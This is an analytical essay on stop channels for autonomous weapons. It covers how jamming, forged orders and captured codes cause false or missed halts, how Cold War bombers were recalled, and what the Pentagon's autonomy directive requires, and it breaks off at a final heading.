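# Fail-safe and fail-operational design of military halt channels under attack

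## What a halt channel is and what it means for one to fail safe

A halt channel is the means a commander uses to order weapons or automated forces to stop. It consists of the authority behind the order, the codes that prove the order is genuine, the link that carries it, the receiver, and the mechanism that stops the weapon. A bugler sounding the retreat was a kind of halt channel, but in a modern one the receiver is a machine and the link usually uses radio frequencies that the enemy can also use.

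The difficulty arises because the owner and the enemy share the same airwaves. An enemy who can send the stop order can defend against a weapon more cheaply than by shooting it down, and one who can block the order can make the weapon do harm that its owner no longer wants.

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) stated that weapons that select and attack targets on their own generally did not yet exist. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes what were probably the first deaths caused by such weapons. Two years before that article, a swarm of ten drones using software to pick targets struck a field near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine and killed at least two soldiers. In July 2026, weapons of the same kind killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia.

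### From the commander's decision to a stopped weapon

Suppose a brigade has sent twenty attack drones to search a valley and strike any armoured vehicle they find. An hour into the flight, the commander learns that a ceasefire began at noon, and she decides to call the drones off.

The first part of the channel is her authority. She must be entitled to stop these drones, and the people further along must accept that she is. If only the division may cancel the mission, her order goes no further. An operator then turns the decision into a message and attaches a code that the drones can check, so whoever holds the codes is also part of the channel. The link consists of the transmitter, any relay aircraft or satellite, and the air in between. On board each drone, a receiver picks the signal out of the noise, checks the code and passes the order to the flight computer. The last part is the stopping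 mechanism, which may be software that abandons the search, a switch that opens the firing circuit or a charge that breaks up the airframe. It puts the drone into its safe state, the condition a system enters when it stops, such as holding fire, returning, disarming or self-destructing.

A stop succeeds only if all five parts work. If each part works 99 times in 100 and failures are independent, one drone stops about 95 times in 100. The twenty drones share one authority, one set of codes and one link, but each has its own receiver and stopping mechanism, so 43 parts must work to stop the whole swarm. That happens about 65 times in 100. These figures are invented for illustration and assume no attack.

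The halt order also has to arrive in time. Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, classifies machines by what they do when their operator does nothing. A semi-autonomous machine performs a task and then waits for approval. A supervised autonomous machine continues until somebody halts it. A fully autonomous machine continues, and its operator cannot step in. The halt channel matters most for the supervised machine, because a semi-autonomous machine stops anyway if its operator doesn't respond, and a fully autonomous machine has no working halt channel.

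Scharre measures the danger by "damage potential", the harm a failing system can do before a human corrects it. It grows with the hazard of the task and with the time between failure and correction. That time includes communication delays and the time a person needs to notice the problem and decide how to respond. In his most extreme case, the weapon keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. A stop order that arrives after that cannot prevent any of the damage, even if the codes and the radio worked correctly.

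### Four ways to fail

Designers settle in advance what happens when part of a system breaks or goes silent, and four terms describe their choices.

When a fail-safe system fails, it goes to the state its designers judge least harmful, which for a weapon usually means stopping. The brakes of a heavy truck are fail-safe. Air pressure holds them off, and if a line bursts, springs push them on without anyone having to notice the leak or send a signal. The term entered military use through a 1958 procedure for American nuclear bombers.

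A fail-secure system stays closed to outsiders and accepts no command that lacks proof. Electric door locks can be fail-safe or fail-secure, and *FAQs about fail safe and fail secure* (2022), from the door hardware reference site iDigHardware, explains the difference in terms of power. A fail-safe lock needs power to stay locked, so it unlocks in a power cut, while a fail-secure lock needs power to unlock, so it stays locked. On most doors the choice is easy because it affects only people coming in, since anyone inside can turn the handle and leave with or without power. Building owners mostly choose fail-secure.

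American building codes require a fail-safe lock on the stair side of doors between an office floor and a fire stair, because people fleeing down a stair that fills with smoke may need to get back onto a floor and find another way out. *Fail safe vs. fail secure*, an article in the building trade magazine Construction Specifier, explains that the lock needs constant power to keep the stair-side lever locked. When a fire alarm or a power failure cuts that power, the lever unlocks.

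A fail-safe lock on a stairwell door opens for anyone when the power goes out. A tenant caught in smoke on the stairs can get back onto the floor, but so can a thief who has cut the power. A fail-secure lock would keep both of them out. No lock setting can be both fail-safe and fail-secure in a power cut, because the loss of power carries no information about who is outside. Building codes require the door to open for the tenant, which seems right for offices, where a theft is less serious than a death and most power cuts are accidents. The designer of a weapon cannot assume that a power cut is an accident, since the enemy will try to cause one.

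A fail-operational system keeps doing its job after a fault. Aviation has the most careful definitions, because an airliner landing itself in fog cannot simply switch off. EASA's *CS-AWO Issue 2* (2022), the European aviation regulator's rules for flying in poor visibility, first describes a lower standard, "fail-passive". After a failure, a fail-passive landing system leaves the aircraft in trim and on its path, but the pilot must take over and finish the landing. In a fail-operational system, the part that still works completes the approach and touchdown. Such a system typically has two autopilots, each with its own monitor, or three autopilots, so that if one fails the other two can still check each other.

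A fail-operational system is only required to keep operating fully through one fault. After a first failure that uses up its reserve, it has to behave as a fail-passive system. The right response to that failure depends on whether it happens above or below an "alert height", which the rules set at least 30 metres above the ground. If a required backup fails above that height, the crew normally breaks off the approach and climbs away. Below it, they ignore the failure and land, presumably because an abrupt change of plan so near the runway is riskier.

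Backups help only if they do not all fail together. EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022) opens the rules on failures, which go on to require special precautions against redundant parts disengaging at the same moment. Engineers can take such precautions against wear and loose connectors, but an enemy attacks whatever the backups share. For example, one jammer silences two radios that use the same frequencies.

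In a fail-deadly system, lost contact leads to an attack, or to permission for one. A hand grenade with its pin out is a simple example, because only the thrower's grip keeps it from going off. British missile submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister telling the captain what to do if the government at home has been destroyed, and those instructions may permit a nuclear strike. Governments build such arrangements to persuade an enemy that destroying the commander will not prevent retaliation.

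### A force that keeps fighting and a channel that keeps working

In military use, "fail-operational" is misleading unless the writer specifies what keeps working. After a fault, a fail-operational force keeps fighting, while a fail-operational halt channel can still deliver a stop. A weapon can have either property without the other.

If one of the drones over the valley loses its radio and goes on hunting vehicles on stored instructions, the force is fail-operational but the halt channel has failed. A commander who has to keep a ceasefire can no longer stop that drone, even though its manufacturer could accurately call it resilient. If the drone also has a satellite receiver, the stop order can still reach it when the main radio fails, and the drone turns for home. In that case the halt channel is fail-operational, regardless of how well the drone fights.

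The two designs can also work in sequence. A drone could obey stop orders over its second link after losing the first, and stop automatically after losing both. Its halt channel would be fail-operational for one fault and the drone would be fail-safe after two, much as the landing system keeps working after a first failure and hands over to the pilot after a second.

### Two errors and three attacks

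A halt channel can fail in two ways. In a false halt, the force stops when its owner wants it to continue, which may leave infantry without cover halfway across a field. In a missed halt, the force continues when its owner wants it to stop, and it may kill people an hour after a ceasefire. Either error can happen by accident or be caused by an enemy, who has three ways of attacking the channel.

Forging, also called spoofing, means sending a false order that the receiver accepts as genuine. A forged stop causes a false halt. If the weapon also accepts orders to resume, a forged one can undo a real stop and cause a missed halt.

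Jamming drowns the link in noise so that genuine messages do not arrive. The result depends on what the weapon is designed to do when it receives no messages for a set time. If it stops, jamming causes a false halt. If it carries on, jamming can cause a missed halt whenever the owner wants it to stop.

Capture means taking the codes or the people who hold them, by theft, bribery, threat or seizing a command post. It is the most complete of the attacks because orders from a captured channel pass every test the receiver can apply. The enemy can then halt the force at will, or withhold the order to keep the owner from halting it.

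Cryptographic authentication is the standard defense against forged orders. In its simplest form, the sender and the receiver share a secret key, a long random number. The sender runs the order and the key through a mathematical function and attaches the resulting short tag. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the tags differ. An enemy without the key has to guess, and a single guess at a 128-bit tag succeeds with a probability of 1 in 2<sup>128</sup>, or about 1 in 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>. A running number in each message lets the receiver reject an old order that the enemy has recorded and replayed. Authentication cannot make a message arrive, however. Secret keys can also steer a radio from frequency to frequency, which makes jamming harder, but a strong enough jammer can still block the message. Authentication also does not help after the enemy captures a key,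 because they can use it to produce correct tags.

### Two films about a recall

Two films of 1964 show this gap between rejecting false orders and receiving true ones. In Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove*, a deranged American general, Jack D. Ripper, sends his B-52 bombers to attack the Soviet Union. The crews switch their radios to a device that passes only messages preceded by a three-letter code, which Ripper alone knows. The device would block forged Soviet orders, but it also blocks the President's real ones. Trying every combination would take two days, and the bombers were two hours from their targets when the order went out. Ripper shoots himself, and a British officer works out the code from the general's doodles. The recall then reaches every surviving bomber except one, whose radio equipment a Soviet missile has wrecked. That bomber drops its bomb and sets off a Soviet doomsday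 machine. In the terms above, the recall was blocked first by a code holder who had become an attacker, and then by a failed receiver.

In Sidney Lumet's film *Fail Safe*, based on the 1962 novel by Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler, an electrical fault gives one group of bombers what looks like a valid order to attack Moscow. Attempts to call them back fail because of Soviet jamming and American safeguards against a fraudulent recall. Late in the film, the Soviets stop jamming and radio contact resumes. The group's commander hears his wife begging him to turn round, but he flies on because he fears a Soviet trick.

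The Air Force refused to cooperate with Lumet's production, and a notice at the end of the film gives the official position that real safeguards rule out such events. Many reviewers also found the accidental attack order hard to believe. They may have been right, and neither plot is evidence about how real bombers worked, but the problem with the recall does not depend on how the attack begins. A crew trained to distrust any voice an enemy could imitate will also distrust a genuine recall that arrives without proof, and a crew with a broken receiver will not hear the recall at all.

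Drones have no crew to judge whether to trust a voice on the radio, so their designers must decide before launch what a halt channel should do when an enemy forges, jams or captures it. They must also determine whether an owner can reliably stop its own force without letting the enemy stop it too.

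## Why a jammed weapon cannot tell whether its owner wants it to stop

Suppose that an enemy cannot forge orders to a drone. The drone's receiver can then pick up a valid order to stop, a valid message to continue, or nothing. The drone obeys any valid message it receives. But a strong enough jammer can block either message, so a drone that receives nothing cannot tell which message was sent, if any.

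On the day of the ceasefire, the commander orders the drone to stop, and the enemy jams the order so that her side will be blamed for breaking the truce. On a day of battle, she orders it to continue, and the enemy jams that message to protect its vehicles. The drone's receiver picks up the same noise on both days. Its software can act only on what reaches it, so it must do the same thing both times. Stopping would be a false halt on the day of battle, and carrying on would be a missed halt on the day of the ceasefire.

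The designer can choose between these errors by setting the rule for silence, but no rule avoids both. A faster processor would not help, because the weapon lacks the information it needs. A jamming detector could usefully distinguish an attack from a broken transmitter, but the enemy is jamming on both days, so detecting the jamming would not show whether the owner wants the weapon to stop.

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) defines two situations as indistinguishable to a computer that exchanges messages with others if it has the same view in both. Its view can depend only on what it started with and what it has observed since. In the paper's technical sense, a computer "knows" a fact only if the fact holds in every situation it cannot distinguish from the present one. A jammed drone has the same view whether its owner wants it to stop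 or to continue, so it does not know which its owner wants.

Nobody seems to have published the full argument as it applies to weapons, although it follows from this definition in a few steps. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, came close in an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He proposed that an autonomous weapon should lose permissions as its evidence degrades, and he considered the objection that an enemy who knows this will jam continuously and create a sanctuary. He replied that leaving the weapon's permissions unchanged does not defeat the jamming either, and merely "converts uncertainty into permission". Oktenli thus covered both errors, a false halt in the objection and a missed halt in his reply, but he did not go on to argue that a jammed weapon must risk one or the other.

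### Leaving the decision to chance

Making the drone's response random does not remove the trade-off between false halts and missed halts. Suppose a drone stops with probability *p* when it receives no message. Under complete jamming, it makes a false halt with probability *p* when its owner wants it to continue and a missed halt with probability 1 − *p* when its owner wants it to stop, so the two probabilities always add up to 1. Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.9, for example, lowers the probability of a missed halt from 0.5 to 0.1 but raises the probability of a false halt from 0.5 to 0.9.

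The software cannot use a different *p* on each day, because that would require detecting which day it is. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) gives the standard lemma behind this step, that a computer reaches a given decision with equal probability in any two situations it cannot distinguish.

Jamming often fails. Suppose it blocks either message with probability *j*, every unjammed message arrives, and the drone halts on silence with probability *p*. The probability of a false halt is then *jp* and that of a missed halt is *j*(1 − *p*), which add up to *j*. If *j* is 0.3, a drone that always halts on silence has a false-halt probability of 0.3 and never misses a halt, while one that halts on silence half the time has a probability of 0.15 for each error. Changing *p* lowers one probability only by raising the other equally, so reducing the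 total requires lowering *j*.

Each of these probabilities is conditional on what the owner wants, so their sum is not the chance that a given mission goes wrong. If the owner wants to call off one mission in fifty, a drone that always carries on will be wrong in one mission in fifty, even under complete jamming. That average is not very reassuring if the enemy chooses when to jam, because an enemy who wants to wreck a ceasefire needs to succeed only on the day it begins.

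Random choice also works badly for a swarm. If each of the twenty drones tosses its own fair coin, ten of them stop on average, and all twenty stop only about once in a million times. On average, half the swarm would abandon an attack the commander still wanted, and half would keep attacking after a truce. The drones could all act alike by sharing one random number stored before launch, but the probability of wrongly stopping and the probability of wrongly continuing would still add up to 1.

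### The generals who never attack

The jammed drone's situation resembles the coordinated attack problem, or "two generals" problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray introduced in 1978. In Halpern and Moses's version, two divisions of an army camp on hilltops on either side of an enemy in the valley. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals can communicate only by a messenger, who takes an hour to make the trip and may be captured.

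General A sends General B a message to attack at dawn. A will not attack unless he knows that the message arrived, so B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. B knows that A will not attack without the acknowledgement, so B needs to know that it arrived too. A must then acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on.

The proof that no number of messages is enough works backwards. Suppose a plan succeeds after a certain number of deliveries. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Because the generals only ever attack together, the other general must also attack even if that message is lost, so the plan works without it. The same reasoning removes each earlier message in turn, until B must attack on a plan he has never heard of. *Common knowledge revisited* states that any correct procedure guarantees that neither general ever attacks.

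The two generals problem and the jammed drone both involve someone who cannot tell whether a message was sent or received, but a halt order requires much less than a joint attack. A drone can stop without knowing whether its commander knows it has stopped, so one delivered message is enough. The generals cannot be certain of attacking together even if every messenger gets through. However, they can always stay in camp without harm, while the jammed drone has no safe choice because both stopping and carrying on can be wrong.

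This difference explains why randomness helps the generals more than it helps the drone. In George Varghese and Nancy Lynch's method, the generals exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds, *R*. One general draws a secret number between 1 and *R* and sends it with his messages. Each general counts the layers of confirmation he has received, and attacks only if he has learned the secret number and his count has reached it. The counts differ by at most one, so the generals disagree only if the enemy cuts off the messages exactly at the secret number. The probability of that is 1/*R*, or 1 per cent for a hundred rounds. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum proved that no method can do better, which closed a small gap left by an earlier bound of 1/(*R* + 1).

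The guarantee holds only if the enemy cannot adapt to the coin tosses. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) states this as the assumption that the pattern of lost messages is independent of the tosses. Even then, the method does not help the drone. If the enemy stops every messenger from the start, both generals stay in camp, and the rules of the puzzle count that as agreement. But a drone that receives no messages still cannot tell whether its owner wants it to stop.

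### Why three channels help against faults

Engineers who build emergency shutdown systems for chemical plants also face two opposite errors, and they have found a way to reduce both. A system can fail to shut the plant down when pressure runs too high, or it can shut the plant down without cause, which is called a spurious trip. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, lists the harms of spurious trips as lost production, mistakes during the restart, and operators who lose trust in the system and bypass it.

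Ye gives the example of a pipeline with two safety valves in series. This is a 1-of-2 rule, because either valve can stop the flow. The pipeline stays open in an emergency only if both valves stick, but a single valve closing by mistake also stops the flow. A *k*-of-*n* rule acts only when at least *k* of *n* channels agree, so a false trip needs *k* channels to err, and a missed trip needs *n* − *k* + 1 of them to fail. A 2-of-2 rule, under which both channels must call for a shutdown, makes false trips less likely but misses a shutdown if either channel fails.

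The usual compromise is a 2-of-3 rule. Suppose each of three channels fails independently with probability *q*. The rule gives the wrong result if exactly two channels fail (probability 3*q*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *q*)) or all three do (probability *q*<sup>3</sup>), for a total probability of 3*q*<sup>2</sup> − 2*q*<sup>3</sup>. The table applies the same calculation to a halt channel, assuming each part has a 1% chance of missing a real stop and a 1% chance of signaling a false one.

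| Rule for stopping | Probability of a missed halt | Probability of a false halt |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1-of-2 | 0.0001 | 0.0199 |
| 2-of-2 | 0.0199 | 0.0001 |
| 2-of-3 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

PTQ (2024), a refining-industry magazine, also reports that a 2-of-3 rule greatly reduces both errors, although a 1-of-2 rule is at least as good at preventing missed trips and a 2-of-2 rule at preventing spurious ones. For the drone with a coin, the two errors added up to the same total whatever the designer did. With the 2-of-3 rule, the total falls from 0.02 to 0.0006, because when one channel breaks, the other two still carry information about whether to stop.

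That gain depends on the channels failing separately. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, allows for shared causes with a "beta factor", the fraction of failures that affect all the channels at once. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) gives an example of three pressure sensors under a 2-of-3 rule, tested once a year, where a tenth of failures have a shared cause. Together, the sensors fail to respond about once in 4,200 emergencies. By the same formulas, one sensor alone would fail about once in 450, and three fully independent sensors about once in 50,000. Shared causes account for about 93 per cent of the remaining risk.

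The tenth in that example describes accidents such as a batch of faulty parts. A jammer that covers all three channels is a deliberate shared cause. Suppose it succeeds with probability 0.3, and the drone carries on when it receives no signal. With one channel that otherwise fails once in 100 times, the probability of a missed halt is 0.307. With three channels under a 2-of-3 rule, it is 0.3002, so the second and third radios barely reduce the risk. If the drone instead stops when it receives no signal, the jammer causes false halts at about the same rate.

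IEC 61508 includes malicious acts among the hazards designers should consider, but its failure formulas describe hardware that breaks at random. According to Genorma's *IEC 61508-2 ED3*, Part 2 of the next edition adds requirements on common-cause failures. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* expects that edition in early 2027. A better estimate of beta, the fraction of failures with a common cause, would still not describe an opponent. *A Probabilistic Characterization of Random and Malicious Communication Failures* (2017), a paper on networked control systems, notes that coordinated attackers can make failures on different links depend on one another and follow no random pattern. When a message must cross several links in a row, the worst case comes from attackers who jam only one at a time. A stop order relayed through an aircraft has this weakness, since the enemy can block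 it by jamming either the link up to the aircraft or the link down to the drone.

Extra channels help if the enemy cannot jam all of them. *Silence* (Goren and Moses, 2018) works out when a computer can learn something from hearing nothing. If a sender is certain to report a problem and the report is certain to arrive, silence means that there is no problem. If up to *f* senders may crash, it takes silence from *f* + 1 of them to prove this, because at least one of them must be working. The paper assumes that senders can crash but links always work, though the same reasoning applies to jammed links. Suppose a commander would send any stop order to a drone over three links, and the enemy can jam at most two. Silence on all three then means that she has not ordered a stop, and the drone can safely carry on. If the enemy can jam all three, the drone can no longer infer this from silence.

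### Where the argument could fail

Everything so far takes the jammer's rate of success as given, but radio engineers work to lower it. *Deep Q-Network Based Resilient Drone Communication* (2026) describes a small neural network that chooses which frequency a drone's radio jumps to next, so that a jammer cannot learn the pattern. Reducing the jammer's strength from 1.2 times that of the signal to half of it raised the link's rate of success by only 1 per cent, because the link was limited by how predictable its jumps were. In *Resilient Control Loops in Autonomous Vehicles Under Adversarial Jamming via Spectral Perception* (2026), a mobile robot detected jamming and switched to another network in 141 milliseconds on average, and it strayed from its path 79 per cent less than when its software reconnected in the ordinary way. The experiment used a jammer that transmits a steady signal and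 left jammers that follow a link from band to band for later work.

Results like these lower *j* against a particular jammer, and jammers change. A 2024 opinion article in Breaking Defense described a contest in Ukraine in which a technique that works one week may be useless the next. At the time, Russian forces were consistently disrupting drone control links and getting better at degrading Starlink satellite service. A designer who fixes the rule for silence at the factory cannot know what *j* will be when the drone flies.

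The argument also depends on a deadline, because an owner who can wait may outlast the jammer. King, Pettie and colleagues (2012) showed this for battery-powered radios in *A Resource-Competitive Jamming Defense*. In their model, sending, listening and jamming each use one unit of energy per time slot. Their procedure is certain to deliver the message eventually, and if the jammer uses *T* units, the sender and the receiver each use about *T*<sup>0.62</sup> on average, up to a constant factor. Ignoring that factor, they would each use about 300 units against 10,000 units of jamming, so the jammer's battery would run out first.

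Waiting for the jammer to run out of power would suit a sensor network that needs a security update by the end of the week. But a drone may find its target in ten minutes, and a jammer powered by a truck's generator will not run out in that time. The designer can also give the weapon a permission to operate that expires unless the owner renews it. This limits how long the weapon can keep operating after it misses a halt command, but it lets the enemy stop the weapon by jamming the renewals.

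A drone has sources of information besides its radio. If the commander knows before launch that a ceasefire may begin at noon, she can store the time on board, and the drone can stop at noon without an order. Its cameras may show soldiers surrendering, or a market where the map shows a depot. Oktenli suggests that some kinds of target could remain open to attack during jamming if several independent sensors on the weapon agree about them. Such evidence helps the drone tell whether its owner wants it to stop only to the extent that it differs between the day of the ceasefire and the day of battle, and often it won't. After a truce is signed in a distant capital, the same armoured vehicles may still stand in the same field, and the sensors can confirm that a vehicle is a tank but not that the owner still wants to destroy it.

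The last option is a partial stop, between stopping outright and carrying on in full. Oktenli wants commanders to decide before the mission what a weapon in a degraded state may still do once it has lost permission to fire, such as navigate, track a target, relay data or return to a set area. A drone that holds its fire and keeps the column in view still behaves identically on both days. But if the jamming lifts after ten minutes, it can resume the attack or go home as ordered, and the delay may do less harm than either error would have.

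If one clean signal fully restores the drone's permission, the enemy can influence when the weapon may fire by switching a jammer on and off. Oktenli points out that such pulses can be cheaper than continuous jamming and harder to locate. He proposes that the weapon lose a permission immediately and regain it only after good evidence has persisted for some time, an independent source has confirmed it, or an operator has given fresh approval.

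## The case for stopping when contact is lost

People who want weapons to stop when they lose contact accept that a jammed weapon has to risk either a false halt or a missed halt. They argue that a false halt usually does less harm, because a drone that holds its fire by mistake can often attack later, while nobody can undo an explosion. They conclude that a weapon should hold back if it cannot confirm that its owner still wants an attack.

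The less often the owner wants to stop, the worse a missed halt must be, compared with a false one, to justify stopping whenever contact is lost. Let *q* be the fraction of lost-contact missions that the owner wants to call off, *M* the harm from a missed halt, and *F* the harm from a false halt. A drone that always carries on does *qM* of harm per lost-contact mission on average, and one that always stops does (1 − *q*)*F*. Stopping does less harm when *M*/*F* is greater than (1 − *q*)/*q*. If the owner wants to call off one in five of these missions, a missed halt has to be more than 4 times as bad as a false one. At one in fifty, it has to be more than 49 times as bad.

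A nuclear attack launched on a false alarm would surely pass either test. A drone strike on an empty truck an hour after a ceasefire might not, especially if stopping would leave infantry exposed, because any resulting deaths would also be irreversible. The case for stopping is therefore strongest when a mistaken attack would be catastrophic and an abandoned mission could easily be repeated. American nuclear bombers in 1958 fitted that description well.

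### Bombers that turned back without an order

Strategic Air Command, which ran the American nuclear bomber force, kept some of its aircraft on alert, but a surprise attack could still have destroyed them on the ground. The Air Force chief of staff complained of marginal early warning, slow decisions and a lack of authority to launch the alert bombers. Launching at the first alarm would save them, but a false alarm would then send nuclear weapons towards the Soviet Union.

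The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, a top-secret paper since published by the State Department, describes a procedure the Air Force called "Fail Safe". Before take-off, officers briefed the crews to turn for home at a given point on their route unless they had received a "go" word, an explicit order to continue to their targets. The procedure became known as positive control. On 1 March 1958, the chief of staff instructed the head of Strategic Air Command to launch the alert force this way automatically in a defense emergency.

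The procedure was meant to get bombers into the air sooner. Because the bombers would turn back unless they were ordered to continue, the Air Force could launch them on evidence too weak to justify an attack. The chief of staff wrote that it could do so "without the slightest risk should the alert prove to be false". That was an overstatement, because Soviet radar operators watching the bombers approach could not know the crews' instructions.

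In tests over the preceding months, the "go" word had reached 95 per cent of the aircraft. At that rate, if 100 bombers were ordered to attack, about 95 would go on and 5 would miss the word and turn back. After a false alarm, nobody would send the word, so all 100 would turn back even if their radios failed.

If the bombers had instead flown on unless they received a recall, and a recall also reached 95 per cent of them, a false alarm would have left 5 of the 100 bombers on their way to Soviet targets, on average. If the radio failures were independent, the chance of all 100 crews hearing the recall would be 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6 per cent. To raise that chance to 99 per cent, the recall would have to reach each aircraft 9,999 times in 10,000. The table shows how many of the 100 bombers would go on to their targets under each rule.

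| Rule for silence | State of the radio link | Attack ordered | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn back | Reaches 95% of aircraft | 95 | 0 |
| Turn back | Completely jammed | 0 | 0 |
| Carry on | Reaches 95% of aircraft | 100 | 5 |
| Carry on | Completely jammed | 100 | 100 |

Under positive control, a jammer can never send a bomber to its target by mistake, but it can keep bombers from attacking. If it blocked the "go" word to half of the aircraft that would otherwise have heard it, 47 or 48 would go on. If it blocked the word completely, the entire force would fly home without the Soviet Union firing a shot. The memorandum forecasts a success rate close to 100 per cent with better equipment but does not mention jamming, so its test result is a poor guide to how many crews would have heard the word in a war. The rule also does not protect against a false "go" word that passes the crew's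 checks, which is roughly how the trouble starts in the film *Fail Safe*.

Burr (2001) gives a slightly different account in *Launch on Warning*, a collection of declassified documents with commentary. The bombers would circle at "failsafe" locations in the Arctic, near Soviet territory, until ordered to bomb or return. Circling would have given commanders more time to get a message past a jammer, at least until fuel ran low, but it would also have kept the crews within easier reach of Soviet transmitters. In both versions, a crew needed the "go" word only once. After that it could reach its target without radio contact, and a commander who changed his mind had to rely on a recall getting through.

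### Missiles that could not turn back

The 1958 memorandum distinguished sharply between bombers and ballistic missiles. Future radars might report false targets, and the chief of staff did not want to answer an unconfirmed warning with missiles that nobody could turn back. Test ranges could destroy a stray missile by radio, but the missiles he described had no equivalent of the bombers' turn-back point.

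The planning board of the National Security Council reached a similar conclusion in July 1960. According to Burr, the radar system then under construction would give at most fifteen minutes' warning of a missile attack. The board thought it "questionable" whether American doctrine would permit launching "irrecallable" missiles on warning alone. Since the missiles could not stop by default, the board wanted stronger evidence before launch, from a reliable system for reporting actual nuclear explosions on American soil.

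Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defense secretary, reportedly told a general that the United States would never launch on warning while the two of them were in office, even if that meant building 10,000 missiles. Despite such doubts, the American war plan included an option to launch on warning by 1979.

A year later, warning systems indicated that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way. The national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was about to telephone President Carter, who would have had perhaps three to seven minutes to decide, when he learned that other systems showed no attack. Someone had put a training tape into a warning computer. Bombers launched on that alarm under positive control would have returned, but missiles would have continued to their targets.

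### Human circuit breakers

In 2003, an American Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed their pilots. Its operators were beside it and could disable it before it hit anyone else. In *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*, published in Defense One, Scharre asked what would happen if operators could not physically reach a malfunctioning or hacked weapon. A software kill switch would help only if the communications link still worked and the weapon still responded to commands.

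In his view, testing cannot remove this danger because testers can prepare a system only for risks they know about. He therefore proposed "human circuit breakers", people able to halt an autonomous system when it begins to fail. He took the idea from the stock market. On 6 May 2010, an automated sale interacted with high-speed trading programs, and the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes. Regulators responded with circuit breakers that suspend trading when prices plunge.

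Scharre's point about kill switches largely supports stopping a weapon when contact is lost, though he did not argue that lost contact alone should trigger a halt. When an enemy cuts the link to a distant weapon, a human can no longer act as its circuit breaker, and the weapon will stop only if its designers have made it stop on its own.

The stock market comparison also has a weakness. A trading halt stops buyers and sellers together, so nobody can exploit the pause by continuing to trade on that exchange, but a weapon's circuit breaker stops one side while the other keeps shooting. If losing contact triggers the breaker, the enemy can also trigger it by cutting communications.

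### What the Pentagon requires

The American military's main policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Scharre led the group that drafted the original. The directive covers "semi-autonomous" weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected, and "autonomous" ones, which can select and engage targets themselves.

The earlier version of the Department of Defense directive contained an explicit rule for lost contact, which applied to semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, such as armed drones. "In the event of degraded or lost communications", such a weapon was not to select and engage any target that an authorized operator had not already selected. This was only a partial stop, because a drone sent against a particular tank could finish its attack after losing contact, even if its commander was trying to call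 it off. The rule also did not cover drones like the twenty over the valley, which are autonomous because "any armoured vehicle" is a class of targets rather than a selection by an operator.

The current directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), no longer contains this rule or any other instruction specifically for lost contact. The change may matter less than it seems, because semi-autonomous weapons are now exempt from a special review by senior officials only if they have no mode meant for autonomous operation. A drone designed to start choosing its own targets when its link fails would have such a mode, so unless another exemption applied, three senior officials would have to approve it before development and three before it entered service. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

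The closest thing to a stop rule in the 2023 text is a requirement that a weapon complete its attacks within the time, area and other constraints its commander intended. If it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". A jammed weapon cannot obtain that input, so it must stop once it passes one of these limits. Scharre (2023) concludes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons without bounds in time and geography. Within those bounds, a weapon that loses contact does not have to stop unless the commander made contact one of the constraints. On the day of the ceasefire, a jammed drone still inside its valley and its permitted hour could keep attacking without breaking this rule.

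The directive also requires controls to provide "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions". For weapons that use AI, the Pentagon's principles call for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This second requirement covers unintended behavior, but a drone that attacks because it has not received news of a truce is working as designed. A commander who wants to recall it therefore has to rely on the first, more general requirement. Neither passage specifies what should happen if the order to deactivate does not arrive.

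The directive counts enemy interference as a failure. Its list of causes includes "communications degradation", cyber-attacks, "jamming, spoofing, decoys" and other enemy countermeasures, and designers must minimize the probability and consequences of failures. The glossary adds that minimizing them "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". The aim is to reduce unintended attacks to an acceptable level while meeting the mission's objectives. Human Rights Watch (2023), which favors a ban on weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, replied that never engaging might be the appropriate result for such weapons. The Pentagon thus weighs the harm a false halt does to the mission against the danger of unintended attacks, while Human Rights Watch would fully accept that harm for a whole class of weapons.

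The directive's definition of an "operator-supervised" weapon seems to require more than the rest of the text ensures. Operators must be able to intervene and end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including after a failure. Since jamming is one cause of failure, a strict reading would require either a halt channel that works under jamming or a weapon that stops when the channel is lost. Yet, as Scharre points out, the 2023 revision lets some defensive weapons operate away from their supervisors without special approval. The old text kept supervisors close enough to shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. A remote supervisor has to use a network, which an enemy may be able to jam.

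Human Rights Watch also noticed that the revision dropped a reference to failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". A Pentagon official explained the word "control" had caused confusion. Other passages still require protection against interference by unauthorized parties, so the deletion probably did not remove the duty to guard against a captured halt channel.

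It is hard to tell how much these requirements have affected actual weapons. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the directive's senior review, and in 2023 an official declined to discuss individual systems.

### A revision due in September 2026

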